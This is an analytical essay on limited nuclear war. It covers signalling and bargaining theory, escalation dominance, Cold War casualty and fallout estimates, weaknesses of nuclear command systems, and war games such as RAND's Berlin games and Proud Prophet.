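*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) describes two ways to send a costly signal. A government can sink costs by spending money upfront that it will not get back, for example to mobilise troops. Or it can tie its hands by doing something that will make a later retreat more damaging to itself, such as making a public promise that voters would punish it for breaking. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. They do better on average by tying their hands, even though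 this creates a greater risk of war.

Real military moves usually do some of both. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, points out that a government pays for mobilisation whether or not war comes, but that mobilising also makes it readier to fight by improving its chances of winning. In his model, which includes both effects, bluffing becomes possible again. A strike on airfields is also a mixed case. It brings condemnation and risks retaliation, which an irresolute government would prefer to avoid, but it also slows the Soviet advance, which even an irresolute government would like.

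How far a strike should change the victim's mind depends on how much more often resolved governments strike than unresolved ones. Suppose, again as an illustration, that Soviet leaders think there is a 0.5 probability that Washington is resolved. They believe a resolved government would strike with probability 0.9 and an unresolved one with probability 0.3. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives

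0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75.

The American nuclear strike has raised the belief among leaders in Moscow that the US government is resolved from 0.5 to 0.75. If they instead think an unresolved government would strike with probability 0.8, perhaps because its army is collapsing and it is desperate, the same calculation gives 0.53, so the strike barely changes their belief.

The first set of numbers also implies a drawback to having limited options. If Soviet leaders expect a resolved government to strike nine times in ten and the United States does not strike, the probability they assign to American resolve falls from 0.5 to 0.125. A government that has publicly adopted limited options as the way to demonstrate resolve may therefore signal weakness by holding back.

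Experiments suggest that low-cost signals do little to make a threat credible. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) added two mechanisms to Fearon's list. Instalment costs are fixed costs that a government will pay in the future, such as the upkeep of a nuclear base it has built in an ally's country. Reducible costs are ones it has already paid but can offset later if it carries out its threat. Quek tested all four mechanisms in controlled experiments and found that high costs made a threat more credible in every case. Low-cost signals were more credible than free ones only when the costs were reducible.

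The finding is a reason to doubt that a series of mild steps will convey steadily growing resolve, because the early steps may convey nothing. It may not apply fully to nuclear war, since participants in an experiment are not leaders under nuclear attack, and the first nuclear strike since 1945 would have serious consequences for the attacker. But a second or third small strike could still look like a mild step, since the attacker would already have suffered the political damage of breaking the nuclear taboo.

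For a small strike to work, the victim must also believe that the attacker would escalate further, even though the attacker's own losses would then be much greater. Soviet leaders might conclude that Washington is willing to fire three warheads at airfields and still doubt that it would fire three hundred.

### Superiority at each level of violence

Kahn's *On Escalation* (1965) arranges the levels of escalation as a ladder with 44 rungs and six thresholds. *On War and Violence*, a 1965 review of the book in the Harvard Crimson, describes the bottom rung as an "ostensible crisis", in which neither side takes the other's demands seriously. The top rung is "spasm war", in which a country fires everything it has to cause as much destruction as possible.

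Kahn called the ladder a "methodological device", a convenient list of the options open to two opponents, though many readers took it for a forecast. He thought it showed that there were many paths between a minor crisis and all-out war and that nobody had to follow any of them to the end.

The ladder helps explain escalation dominance, which means having the advantage at each rung an opponent might move to. Kahn's posthumously published definition requires that Soviet leaders always prefer conciliation to continued conflict and escalation. The reasoning starts at the top of the ladder and works down. If Moscow would do badly on the highest rung it could reach, it has no reason to climb there. If it would also do badly on the rung below, it has no reason to climb there either, and so on down to the current fighting. Three warheads on airfields would then present Soviet leaders with a losing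 position that they could not improve by escalating.

Escalation dominance requires far more than a reserve force. Kahn acknowledged that it called for much greater military capability than assured destruction and flexible targeting did, but he thought the promise to defend Western Europe made it necessary. The reasoning fails if a country is at a disadvantage on even one rung, because the opponent can move straight to the rung where it does best. The Soviet team in the 1974 war game did something close to this when it answered strikes in Iran by attacking American aircraft carriers and Guam.

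Kahn also worried about losing the clearest stopping place on the ladder, the line between using nuclear weapons and not using them. Once a war had started, he wrote, no other line was as clear, as well established by convention or as easy to define. He thought two or three uses would weaken it too much for it to remain a strong barrier in serious disputes. He called an American decision to cross it for tactical or even strategic convenience "extremely shortsighted and imprudent". A country that launches a limited nuclear strike gives up the one limit both sides are sure to recognize, and has to hope they can agree on another, such as "military targets only" or "not on Soviet soil", while the fighting goes on.

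### Powell's model of limited retaliation

Most formal work on nuclear crises before the late 1980s was about brinkmanship. Powell (1989), in *Nuclear Deterrence and the Strategy of Limited Retaliation*, instead modeled limited retaliation, in which states inflict limited damage to make the threat of more believable. The model is one of sequential bargaining with incomplete information. States bargain in turns, and each decides whether to punish its rival or concede without knowing everything about that rival, such as how much punishment it would bear.

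A much simpler game than Powell's, with invented numbers, shows how such reasoning works. The Soviet Union has advanced into Germany, and the United States can give in or carry out a limited strike. If it strikes, the Soviet Union can give in or hit back equally hard, in which case the United States gives in. The United States gets 0 if it gives in at the start, gains 10 if the Soviet Union gives in, and loses D if the Soviet Union hits back. Only the Soviet Union knows whether it would give in after a strike. The United States believes it would with probability p, so the United States should strike when 10p is greater than (1 − p)D.

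If each blow does 30 units of damage, the United States should strike only if it thinks the chance of a Soviet concession is above 75 percent. If each blow does 5, a one-in-three chance is enough. Smaller strikes therefore make the United States much more willing to start. They would also make the Soviet Union less afraid of provoking retaliation in a longer game where the Americans could strike again.

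In Powell's full model, too, states prefer relatively small and less destructive options, but having such options may make a nuclear exchange more likely. Supporters and critics of NSDM-242 can both use this result. Schlesinger wanted options that a president might actually order, and the result suggests that smaller ones qualify. It also supports Lord's staff at the State Department, who feared that such options would encourage overreliance on nuclear weapons. Expected deaths fall only if the smaller size of each strike outweighs the greater chance that a strike happens.

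In the simple game, a strike works when the Soviet Union is less resolved than it seemed, and fails when the United States has wrongly guessed that it is. Strikes happen only under uncertainty, because if both governments knew which of them would give up first, that one would do better to concede before anyone fired. The uncertainty that makes a limited strike worth trying also means that some strikes will fail.

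Uncertainty can also prevent the crisis, and Powell found that it may significantly enhance deterrence. Suppose the Soviet Union would gain 10 from an unopposed advance but lose 40 if the United States responded with a limited strike. It should not advance if it thinks the chance of a strike is above 20 percent, so the United States can deter it without convincing it that a strike is certain. This fits Schlesinger's claim that the options were chiefly for deterrence, but it doesn't help much in judging whether using one would stop a war that had already begun.

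Powell also found that counterforce options are desirable even when they cannot limit the total damage an adversary can do. This is surprising because the usual case for attacking missiles and bombers is that destroying them saves lives at home.

His 1990 chapter gives the clearest reason to think that a limited strike could draw a limited reply. A state that has suffered a limited attack still has something to lose, and fear of losing it may restrain its retaliation, whereas after an unlimited attack it would have little reason to hold back. On this view, Soviet leaders would have a reason to spare Washington if the attacker had left Moscow intact.

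Later theorists have developed the idea that fighting can be one stage of a negotiation. *Bargaining and Conflict with Incomplete Information*, by Sanchez-Pages, reviews older models that treat a confrontation as final and predict conflict whenever the parties are optimistic about how an all-out fight would go. In more recent models, the parties can fight a limited confrontation and then resume bargaining. But a nuclear exchange resembles these recent models only if both governments survive it and can still communicate.

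### Restraint that looks like reluctance

An attacker may keep a strike small because it wants a settlement and is holding plenty in reserve, or because it is afraid of what would happen if it did more. The victim can't tell which from the explosions alone.

Warden (2018), in *Limited Nuclear War*, gives the favourable reading. Limits signal that the attacker's aims are bounded, and they keep the violence low enough for the likely losses to remain acceptable. But both sides must find the losses acceptable if the war is to stay limited, and a victim that does can carry on fighting. Kissinger noticed this in 1974, when he complained that a mild strike would encourage the enemy to persevere.

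Restraint backfires when the opponent thinks an unresolved state is more likely than a resolved one to choose a small strike. Suppose Soviet leaders again begin with a belief of 0.5 that the United States is resolved. They think a resolved United States would probably fire dozens of warheads, and would fire as few as three with a probability of only 0.3. They think an unresolved one, looking for a gesture, would fire three with probability 0.4. A three-warhead strike then lowers their belief that the United States is resolved from 0.5 to 0.43.

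A government could try to prevent this by explaining in advance that it always starts small. If Soviet leaders believed that both resolved and unresolved governments would begin with three warheads, a strike of that size would not be evidence for or against Washington's resolve. They would still put the probability that Washington was resolved at 0.5, and Washington would have to rely entirely on its reserve force to persuade them.

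The reserve can resolve the difficulty if the victim already believes, apart from the strike itself, that the attacker will use it. Restraint therefore seems safest for an attacker with survivable forces, a vital interest in the dispute and a record of carrying out its threats, but such an attacker also has the least need to send a signal. Restraint is dangerous for an attacker that strikes because others doubt its commitment. The United States was in that position over Europe, which is why its planners had wanted limited options.

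Planning in detail may make the doubts worse. Arms Control Wonk (2010) argues that nuclear deterrence theory works best as a concept, but that a credible concept needs operational plans, and "when concepts become plans, they strain credulity". Its leading example is limited nuclear war. The argument fairly describes the trouble officers had drafting limited options in the 1970s, but it goes too far as a claim about theory, since a planner can write a definite order to hit three airfields.

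### Jervis's objection and the replies to it

The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989) that American planners had misunderstood what nuclear weapons had changed. Before 1945, a country that won on the battlefield could protect its own people and impose its terms. Once both sides can absorb any attack and still destroy the other, winning at a lower level of violence no longer gives that protection, because the losing side can still escalate and destroy the winner. Jervis concluded that neither side could win a military contest of this kind, and that the outcome of a crisis would depend on how much each side cared and how much risk it would run.

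This most weakens the idea of escalation dominance. Having more or better warheads at rung 25 means little if the opponent can reach rung 44, where both countries are destroyed. It leaves brinkmanship largely intact, which is unsurprising because Schelling was, as Gavin writes in *Book Review Roundtable*, Jervis's forebear, friend and mentor. Jervis could accept that three warheads might frighten Moscow into stopping, but he would attribute this to the increased risk of general war and say that carefully matching weapons to targets contributed little.

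Defenders have answered that all-out war is a choice leaders would have every reason to avoid. Kahn expected governments with reliable command systems and an understanding of controlled response to be "extraordinarily cautious" after a nuclear exchange and not to reply blindly. He also thought people could learn this restraint. When he asked American audiences in the mid-1960s how the president would respond to a Soviet strike that obliterated New York, the overwhelming majority suggested using the hotline. He believed that five years earlier most would have chosen some kind of large attack without even talking to Moscow first. Even if he was right about the change, he was asking Americans in a lecture hall, and their answers are not evidence of what Soviet officers had learned.

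Costlow (2023) argues that leaders who are convinced a nuclear war cannot stay limited may act in ways that make this come true. They will also have no plans for keeping it limited when they most need them. Schelling's arithmetic supports the first point, because a government that expects total destruction whatever it does gains nothing by holding back.

But the prophecy works only if both governments believe a nuclear war can be kept limited. If only one believes it, its confidence may just make it more willing to strike. Costlow's argument is stronger as a case for preparing to stop a nuclear war than for starting one with a small strike. A government could invest in hotlines, durable command posts and ceasefire plans without ever intending to fire first.

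The dispute continues, partly because of China. The Alexander Hamilton Society argues that China's nuclear build-up will leave the United States with the old choice between suicide and surrender when China attacks an ally, and that the United States therefore needs limited options again. *Threading the Needle* (2025), an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, examines threats to use conventional force against a nuclear-armed opponent. Some scholars think a state can take a limited objective this way because the loser would expect a nuclear response to leave it worse off. Scholars of the nuclear revolution reply that the threat of conventional defeat has little coercive value in itself, and that conventional forces coerce by acting as tripwires that might set off something worse. The article proposes a middle position, conventional options theory, and tries to identify when threatening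 a limited conventional success will work.

Theorists disagree about whether the opponent fears the attacker's next deliberate move or fears that events will escape everyone's control. Jervis is more convincing on military advantage, because nobody has explained how superiority at lower levels of escalation would still matter when both sides can destroy each other. But he does not show that limited harm cannot coerce. Powell points out that a victim with something left to lose may restrain itself, and his reasoning depends on both sides being able to destroy each other.

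### What a strike needs in order to coerce

Whichever mechanism is at work, a strike coerces only if the victim connects it to a choice and then makes that choice. The five requirements below come mostly from Schelling's account of how threats of harm succeed. A strike that does not meet one of them may still do military damage, but it is unlikely to coerce. The same requirements apply when a state sabotages a rival's AI project in the hope that the rival's government will halt it.

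1. A known sender. The victim has to know who struck, since otherwise it cannot tell whose demand to meet or whose reserve to fear. A missile launched from American territory identifies its owner, but an attack that looks like an accident does not.

2. A clear demand. Schelling wrote that the victim has to know what the attacker wants, and may also need to know what it does not want. "Halt the advance at the Rhine" is something Soviet leaders could obey. "Show restraint" would leave them guessing how much was enough.

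3. A believable reserve. The attacker must have more harm available, must be able to keep it available under attack, and must seem willing to use it. The victim's doubts are usually about willingness, and a small strike does not always remove them.

4. A believable promise to stop. The victim has to expect clearly less harm if it complies than if it refuses. This is difficult for an attacker whose demands have grown in the past, or whose real aim looks like the destruction of the victim's government or armed forces.

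5. A target able to comply. Schelling remarked that a driver who threatens a collision to get the right of way will fail against an unmanned vehicle. There has to be somebody who receives the message, controls the forces or project in question, and can bear the political cost of giving in. There must also be a bargain available, in which what the attacker wants costs the victim less than the harm it would avoid. Kahn noted that de-escalation is harder to force than escalation, since one aggressive side can start a quarrel but it usually takes two to make an agreement.

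## Technical studies: casualties, and command once nuclear weapons are used

A government can respond to a limited nuclear strike with restraint only if its leaders can see that the damage is limited and can still give orders. Both conditions depend partly on physics, so analysts can calculate some of what the theorists had to assume. In the United States, they began doing so publicly in 1974, when Schlesinger defended the new policy with an estimate of civilian deaths.

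### The Pentagon's estimate and its revision

In March 1974 Schlesinger told a Senate subcommittee that a Soviet strike on American military targets might cause "hundreds of thousands" of civilian casualties, compared with tens or hundreds of millions in an all-out war. Several senators were sceptical, and Clifford Case of New Jersey asked for the basis of the figure. Schlesinger returned in September with computer calculations showing about 800,000 deaths if the Soviet Union fired a one-megaton warhead at each of the 1,054 American missile silos and civilians had extensive shelter and used it. He concluded that nobody could rule out limited attacks by assuming they would kill enormous numbers of people.

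*Limited Nuclear War*, by the physicists Sidney Drell and Frank von Hippel (1976), describes how a panel convened by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment checked the Pentagon's work. Drell sat on the panel. In February 1975 it reported that the estimated death toll was "substantially too low" because the analysts had neglected the intermediate and long-term effects of the explosions. It also objected that the Pentagon had modelled an attack that was evidently not designed to destroy as many missiles as possible. A Soviet general who wanted to do that would use more or bigger weapons, which would kill more people. The panel therefore asked how much military damage each attack would do.

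The Pentagon answered in July 1975 with new figures.

| Soviet attack | American deaths | Silos destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Two 550-kiloton warheads per silo, one on the surface and one in the air | 5.6 million | 42% |
| Two 3-megaton warheads per silo, one on the surface and one in the air | 18.3 million | 80% |
| Two 1-megaton surface bursts per silo, plus strikes on 46 bomber bases and 2 submarine bases | 16.3 million | 57% |

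The lowest of these tolls is seven times the 1974 estimate, and it comes from an attack that would leave more than half the silos intact. Even the heaviest attack would leave over 200 land-based missiles, as well as the submarines at sea. Drell and von Hippel concluded that a strike with few casualties would be militarily insignificant, and that one doing real damage to American forces would kill millions. The Senate committee later wrote that the panel's work had led to much better Pentagon analyses, in a letter included in the Office of Technology Assessment's *The Effects of Nuclear War* (1979).

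Drell and von Hippel's conclusion applies to attacks on missile silos, but a government trying to send a signal could choose other targets. They pointed out that the United States could already hit an airfield or a naval base with a few warheads. If the target was near a town, the Pentagon estimated, the blast from each one-megaton airburst would kill 50,000 to 100,000 people, so three would kill 150,000 to 300,000. Warheads of a few kilotons would kill far fewer. The dispute undermined Schlesinger's claim about counterforce, because the low death toll came from an attack that no competent planner would have chosen. It did not show that every small strike would cause mass casualties.

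### Why the estimates varied so widely

Most of the deaths in these calculations come from fallout. When a warhead explodes at ground level, the fireball melts and vaporises thousands of tons of soil, which mixes with the radioactive debris and rises about eight miles. The larger particles fall within a day or so, over an area stretching hundreds of miles downwind. Silos are mostly in thinly populated country, so the death toll depends less on the blast than on where the particles land and how well people there shelter.

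Fallout deaths depend heavily on burst height, because a fireball that stays clear of the ground creates almost no local fallout. In the Pentagon's calculations, surface bursts caused up to four times as many fallout deaths as airbursts. The two destroyed silos about equally well, but an attacker might still prefer surface bursts because they do not need such precise placement. A bigger explosion also produces more fallout, particularly if more of its energy comes from splitting atoms.

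Casualties depend on the wind, which the attacker cannot control. One hypothetical attack would kill three times as many people in typical March winds as in typical June winds. Drell and von Hippel modeled an attack on Whiteman Air Force Base in Missouri, with two one-megaton surface bursts on each of its 150 silos. The zone in which people indoors would die reached the Illinois-Indiana border with winds averaging 20 miles an hour, and Virginia with winds averaging 60.

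A shelter's protection factor is the outdoor radiation level divided by the level inside. An ordinary house has a factor of about 3, and a basement with earth piled against the walls and windows has a factor of about 20. The Office of Technology Assessment gives an example in which the outdoor level is 60 rems an hour (a rem is a unit of radiation's effect on the body). Someone outside for ten hours receives 600 rems and will almost certainly die, since about 450 rems kills half of those exposed. Someone in the basement for the same time receives 30 rems and will probably live. If the outdoor level is 600 rems an hour, the basement does not provide enough protection.

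The Pentagon assumed that about 60 percent of Americans would reach the best shelter in their area, and that everyone would stay sheltered for 30 days. When its analysts halved the protection factors, projected deaths rose by more than 50 percent. The 30-day assumption matters because fallout decays quickly at first and then slowly. The dose rate drops about sixteenfold for each tenfold increase in time since the explosion. After four days, 40 percent of the radiation a person would absorb from the tenth hour onwards is still to come.

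The number of targets in an attack is a poor guide to the number of deaths, though it is the most obvious measure of the attacker's restraint. The Office noted that an American attack on Soviet silos, bomber bases and submarine bases, using small airbursts in favourable winds and with some warning, would kill far fewer people than an attack on the silos alone with one large surface burst on each. Soviet leaders who counted targets would think the attack on silos alone was more restrained.

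### The 1979 study and newer simulations

The Office's 1979 study compared government calculations from 1974 to 1978 without trying to pick the correct assumptions. The calculations showed that an attack on the American silos would kill between 2 million and 20 million people within 30 days. If the attack also targeted bomber and submarine bases, and people near existing fallout shelters used them, the figure was 14 million. The Office thought tolls below 8 to 10 million required quite optimistic assumptions, but declined to offer a "best estimate" range. It warned that no government could predict the results of a limited attack with any confidence, even without further escalation.

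It also examined a much smaller attack, in which each side fired ten missiles, most carrying several warheads, at the other's oil refineries without trying to spare civilians. The Soviet attack would have destroyed 64 percent of American refining capacity and killed about 5 million people. The American attack would have destroyed 73 percent of Soviet capacity but killed about 1 million, because Soviet refineries were further from people's homes and the American warheads were smaller. If Moscow had struck first and Washington had replied in kind, an American president might have thought the reply too weak because it killed a fifth as many people, although it used as many missiles and destroyed a slightly larger share of refining capacity.

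Older studies used seasonal averages for the weather, but researchers can now simulate particular days. In Scientific American's *Who Would Take the Brunt of an Attack on U.S. Nuclear Missile Silos?* (2023), Sébastien Philippe of Princeton University modelled an attack with one 800-kiloton warhead on each of 450 American silos, and repeated the simulation with the weather of every day of 2021. Radiation killed 1.4 million people on average, 340,000 with the winds of 1 July and 4.6 million with those of 2 December. The average is lower than the 1979 range, but Philippe modelled fewer than half as many silos, with only one warhead for each. He estimated that about twice as many people would die without proper shelter.

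If Philippe is right, the day of the attack can by itself change the death toll more than thirteenfold. An attacker could check the forecast, but according to the 1979 study, nobody could predict the winds accurately even after the explosions. A strike might therefore do several times as much harm as the attacker intended.

Philippe and Stepanov (2023), in *Radioactive Fallout and Potential Fatalities from Nuclear Attacks*, applied the same approach to about 270 silos that China was building near Yumen, Hami and Ordos. They assumed two 300-kiloton surface bursts on each silo, tracked the particles for 48 hours with a US government weather model, and compared the resulting doses with maps of population and building height. On an average day, 4.6 million people in China died if the population sheltered, and 18 million if it did not. Ordos, about 700 kilometres west of Beijing and often upwind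 of it, accounted for 70 percent of the deaths. On the worst days for each country, fallout also killed about 230,000 people in South Korea and 178,000 in Japan, both American allies.

These numbers are rough. Philippe and Stepanov thought the fission yield could be anywhere from 0.3 to 2.4 times their assumption, and that newer fuses, which let a warhead destroy a silo from slightly above it, might halve the fallout. They left out later cancers and any radiation from contaminated food, water and air. According to The Cipher Brief, a 2025 study by the US National Academies noted that today's weapons are generally more accurate and less powerful, which would probably reduce damage to civilian buildings. But Congress had asked the Academies about atmospheric effects other than fallout (Ross 2025, *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*), so their study does not replace these estimates.

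The deaths would come too late to help leaders judge whether an attack was limited. *Fractional Orbital Bombardment Systems* (Wright and Fetter, 2026) gives a timeline for a long-range missile attack on the United States. Satellites detect the launch within about a minute, and analysts work out the launch site and type of missile over the next three. Radars confirm the attack after about ten minutes and improve the prediction of its targets. The warheads explode after about thirty. If the sensors worked and somebody could pass the information on, leaders could therefore learn early that three missiles were coming rather than three hundred, which is the best evidence of restraint they would get.

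### What a controlled war requires of a command system

To retaliate with everything, a country needs some of its weapons to survive and one order to reach them. Fighting a controlled war also requires its leaders to find out what the enemy has hit, choose a reply, deliver it to selected forces, hold the rest back and negotiate, possibly for weeks. *On Limited War, Escalation Control, and Command, Control and Communications* (Waltensperger, 1986), a thesis for the US Naval Postgraduate School, lists damage assessment and a way of ending the conflict among the requirements. It quotes Bruce Blair, a specialist in nuclear command, who called flexible response "an elaborate experiment in conflict resolution" because leaders would have to test, learn and adapt as they went.

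After Kissinger requested a review, NSSM 64, in July 1969, the Pentagon studied whether its command system could control a limited nuclear war. The study is still secret, but Burr recounts that an official history from 1975 summarised its "gloomy" conclusions. The United States had a good capability to carry out a preplanned attack, but its command centres lacked the "combination of survivability and capability" needed for a limited strategic nuclear war. Neither the centre in the Pentagon nor its alternate at Fort Ritchie in Maryland would survive an attack, and the president's airborne command post could do only part of the job. Burr could not find out how Kissinger reacted. Kissinger kept pressing for limited options, so he either thought the Pentagon could fix the problem or did not think it decisive.

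### Ball's argument that control would fail

The Australian strategist Desmond Ball made the fullest public case in *Can Nuclear War Be Controlled?*, which the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS) in London published in 1981. Lin (1983) condensed it under the same title for an electronic discussion list on arms control. Ball first argued that extra radios and command posts help in a plan for massive retaliation, because any one of them might carry the order, but that in a controlled war each part has its own task. If some parts fail, a submarine misses its orders or a bomber group attacks the wrong target, and the enemy sees an attack that nobody in Washington intended.

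He judged that fixed command posts were at least as vulnerable as missile silos, and that more accurate missiles would make them even more vulnerable. The American terminals for the hotline to Moscow were only in those posts, so an attack on Washington would cut the link when the two governments most needed it. Airborne command posts were hard to hit in flight, but they had to land eventually, and they lacked the floor space to process much information.

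Satellite sensors were delicate, and in 1975 natural gas flares temporarily blinded two American satellites. The Soviet Union had tested a weapon that could attack satellites in low orbit. The few ground stations that controlled American satellites had no protection against blast. Radio and radar needed large antennas that could not be hardened, and surface explosions could cut buried cables. Nuclear explosions would also black out high-frequency radio, which commanders used for voice messages.

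A nuclear explosion also produces an electromagnetic pulse, a very short burst of radiation that can drive damaging currents through electronic equipment. Long cables, big antennas and the metal bodies of aircraft collect it. Most American equipment had no protection. The 1963 test ban had ended nuclear tests in the atmosphere, so nobody could test the effects at full scale.

All this could happen even if Soviet commanders spared the American command system. Ball thought they would probably attack it, as their doctrine favoured. He estimated that 2 percent of Soviet warheads could leave the system unable to handle the information needed for a measured response. A war can therefore stay controlled only if both sides avoid attacking some of the most tempting targets. Leaders who feared losing their communications would also feel pressure to use their weapons while they still could.

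Ball thought control was unlikely to last beyond several tens of detonations. He did not claim that a few explosions would bring down the system, or that an order for full retaliation would fail to get through. A 1980 press report, *Doubts about nuclear war abilities*, cites a similar estimate from the IISS's annual survey, which put the limit at 50 to 100. The IISS published both estimates, so they are not fully independent, and both are expert judgements about a kind of war nobody has observed. The location of the explosions would also matter. Fifty small weapons used in Iran would do far less damage to American command posts than five around Washington.

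On Ball's account, Washington could fire three warheads at airfields and still control its forces. After several exchanges, however, it would have trouble keeping the precise control it still needed over its reserve force. Ball concluded that, even with limited options, a president's real choices would be large-scale retaliation or no response.

### Attacks on the leaders themselves

Other analysts studied decapitation, an attack meant to kill a country's leaders or cut them off from their forces. John Steinbruner of the Brookings Institution, who had advised on the 1979 casualty study, argued in his article "Nuclear Decapitation" that about 50 weapons would probably stop the United States from directing its nuclear forces to any coherent purpose. Individual submarine and bomber crews could still retaliate, but nobody could coordinate them. Blair expected both superpowers to "quickly lose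 control over their nuclear arsenals in wartime". Decapitation is useless for coercion because it leaves nobody who can agree to stop.

Some of the alarm may have been meant to draw attention to the problem. Ashton Carter (1985), a physicist who later became US defence secretary, noted that officials had rarely discussed command systems in public until a few years earlier. Many had apparently decided that the subject needed more publicity to get the attention it deserved. Analysts then described the weaknesses "in lurid detail", including the possibility that the United States could not retaliate at all. Ball's claim was more modest, and the Pentagon had reached a similar conclusion in a secret study, which could not have been meant to sway the public.

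The United States has since begun a $1.5 trillion programme to modernise its nuclear weapons and the systems that control them, according to Scientific American. But in November 2026 Wright and Fetter still described a command system with few key targets, whose leaders would rely on aircraft and a handful of bunkers. They estimated that an attacker could hit the White House, the Pentagon, a backup command centre and two air bases with as few as five warheads, or ten to allow for failures. Their estimate is far below Steinbruner's because it covers only the leadership, not the whole communications network.

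Warning time may also be shrinking. In 2021 China tested a system resembling a fractional orbital bombardment system, which puts a warhead into orbit and brings it down before it has circled the Earth. An ordinary missile from the nearest Russian missile field takes about 30 minutes to reach Washington, while a warhead in a very low orbit would take about 18.5. That would cut the time the president and advisers have to relocate or decide from about 20 minutes to roughly 10. They might have only a few minutes if the attacker disguised the weapon as a satellite.

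Wright and Fetter do not think these weapons fundamentally change the threat. The missile would have to carry less than half its usual payload, and the United States would still have time to respond unless the disguise worked. They think an enemy would try decapitation only if it already expected an American nuclear strike. But preparations for a limited strike could create that expectation. Precautions against decapitation also make a war harder to control. A president could protect the ability to retaliate by planning responses in advance or by shortening the time for a decision, but would then have less chance to work out whether an incoming attack was meant to be small.

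### The case that leaders would hold back

Costlow replies in *Can Nuclear War Stay Limited?* that critics are inconsistent, because they expect fear of uncontrolled escalation to keep leaders from starting a nuclear war but to stop restraining them once the first weapons explode. He thinks the fear could grow, since leaders who had imagined winning with tolerable losses would now see the destruction. The Joint Chiefs of Staff made a similar argument in 1977.

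He similarly says that the wish to survive might drive a leader to strike the enemy's remaining weapons, but might equally persuade a leader to give up the original aim of the war. Costlow also quotes a 1986 interview in which Schelling said that a small first use ought to be convincing evidence that the attacker did not intend a big war, because an attacker who expected one would be wasting the chance to begin it on their own terms.

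This is a good answer to the view that escalation is inevitable, which some of Ball's language encourages. Ball wrote that some of the problems suggested "there can really be no possibility of controlling a nuclear war", but the technical evidence about cables and antennas does not prove that. Still, the answer does not address the technical problem that a frightened president who wants to stop may be unable to reach Moscow or recall a bomber. Costlow assumes that leaders keep control of their forces, and in *Restraints at the Nuclear Brink*, his longer study from the same year, he sets the resilience of command systems aside as outside its scope.

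Costlow's conditions for a limited war show how much it depends on communication. Both sides must believe the war can stay limited, both must prefer that to an unlimited war, and each must sense that the other may also believe it can stay limited. Leaders can meet the first two conditions privately, but the third requires them to observe each other's restraint while an attack is wrecking the equipment they would use to do so.

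Defence secretary Harold Brown told Congress in 1981 that he remained "highly skeptical" that anyone could control a limited nuclear exchange, but that to stop trying would be an abdication of responsibility. Technical studies can help by showing which command posts need replacing or which targets, if hit, would spread fallout over a city, but they cannot predict what a president would decide in the roughly seven minutes the American timetable allows for deliberation. After the Cold War, even Soviet officials admitted that they did not know how their political leaders would have reacted to a limited American strike, beyond meeting to discuss it.

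## War games and survey experiments on limited nuclear use

Nobody has seen a government respond to a limited nuclear strike, but researchers can put people in an invented crisis and record what they choose. In a war game, participants play the leaders of rival governments over several moves, and umpires or fixed rules determine what each move achieves. In a survey experiment, respondents read a short scenario and recommend an action. Researchers randomly assign groups to different versions of the scenario so they can attribute a difference in the answers to the detail they changed. These methods have covered subjects ranging from the bombing of North Vietnam, in the Pentagon's SIGMA games, to, more recently, races to build advanced AI.

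### Schelling's Berlin games

In September 1961, less than a month after the Berlin Wall went up, RAND ran a four-day crisis game about the city. The game was Schelling's idea. The Hoover Institution's archive record, *BERLIN CRISIS Game, 1961*, lists two teams of about four players each, with people from the State Department, the Defense Department and the White House. The teams made four moves under free adjudication, meaning umpires used their own judgement to decide what happened. A second Berlin game followed at Camp David, the presidential retreat, from 29 September to 1 October.

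The record contains more about how the games were set up than about how they were played. In a talk published by the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, a speaker names Kissinger among the players and describes a domestic incident that quickly grew into a "nuclear showdown" between the superpowers. That description does not establish that anyone used a nuclear weapon. A veteran of crisis games from this period told the broadcaster WGBH that the designers deliberately put players in situations that called for fairly aggressive action. The veteran had expected that players would be easy to bring to the brink of nuclear war. The first of these games was meant to study decisions at the headquarters of Strategic Air Command, because the designers assumed the war would escalate quickly. After many games, almost nothing had happened at the headquarters, because players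 rarely came close to using nuclear weapons.

This is one person's memory of many games, and a single crisis game with eight officials is a very small sample. Still, the designers were trying to produce escalation and mostly failed, so a scenario that pushed players towards restraint is unlikely to explain the result.

### Proud Prophet

In Proud Prophet, a top secret Pentagon game of June 1983, the players did use nuclear weapons. Frank Jones, a former Pentagon official, reconstructs the game in *Chinese Nuclear Strategy*, an article in War Room, the US Army War College's online journal. Schelling had proposed the game and directed the umpires. Several hundred people from the armed forces, the CIA and the State Department took part over 12 days. The American side used NATO's existing doctrine and a modified version of the SIOP, the US nuclear war plan. Defence secretary Caspar Weinberger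 and General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, made the final decisions through stand-ins so the other players would not know they were involved.

The Pentagon has declassified the official report on the game but blacked out much of it, including the findings. Accounts of what happened during play therefore rest largely on the recollections of two people. Paul Bracken, a political scientist, chronicled the game and later wrote about it in a book. Phillip Karber, who helped create the game and stood in for Weinberger, described it in a 2022 interview, almost forty years later. Accounts differ even about the game's structure. The blog post *Proud Prophet and how nuclear wars end* quotes a popular retelling in which the players worked through many separate scenarios, with and without NATO and with and without China, while Jones describes a single war.

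In that war, Soviet and Warsaw Pact forces attacked West Germany and began to break through. Weinberger ordered a limited strike with low-yield nuclear artillery shells. The Soviet team replied in kind to stop NATO's reinforcements, and the front stabilised. Both sides then used larger weapons against ports, bridges and other infrastructure across Europe, then strategic weapons against military targets, including a Soviet naval base on the Baltic. They explained their actions over a hotline, but neither trusted the other. Finally Weinberger ordered the last stage of NATO's doctrine, massive strikes on Soviet nuclear forces, other military targets and cities, and the war killed half a billion people.

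Jones concludes that Soviet leaders would not accept a ceasefire after a limited strike, though American planners had assumed they would. He cites Karber's observation that the Soviets responded with massive retaliation. This does not fit well with the detailed account of play, in which the Soviet team at first matched the American strike and Weinberger ordered the final escalation. Karber's summary implies that the Soviet team refused to treat the war as limited, while the detailed account suggests that the Americans could not stop either, because their plan prescribed a next step whenever a stage failed.

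The Soviet players were also Americans, mostly from the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, and they used Soviet war plans as American experts understood them. Those experts already believed that Soviet doctrine favoured massive strikes, so a team following such plans would probably escalate. Its behaviour therefore cannot independently confirm that real Soviet leaders would have escalated. The game is better evidence about the American side. Bracken reports that Weinberger and Vessey afterwards discarded several ideas, including the early use of nuclear weapons.

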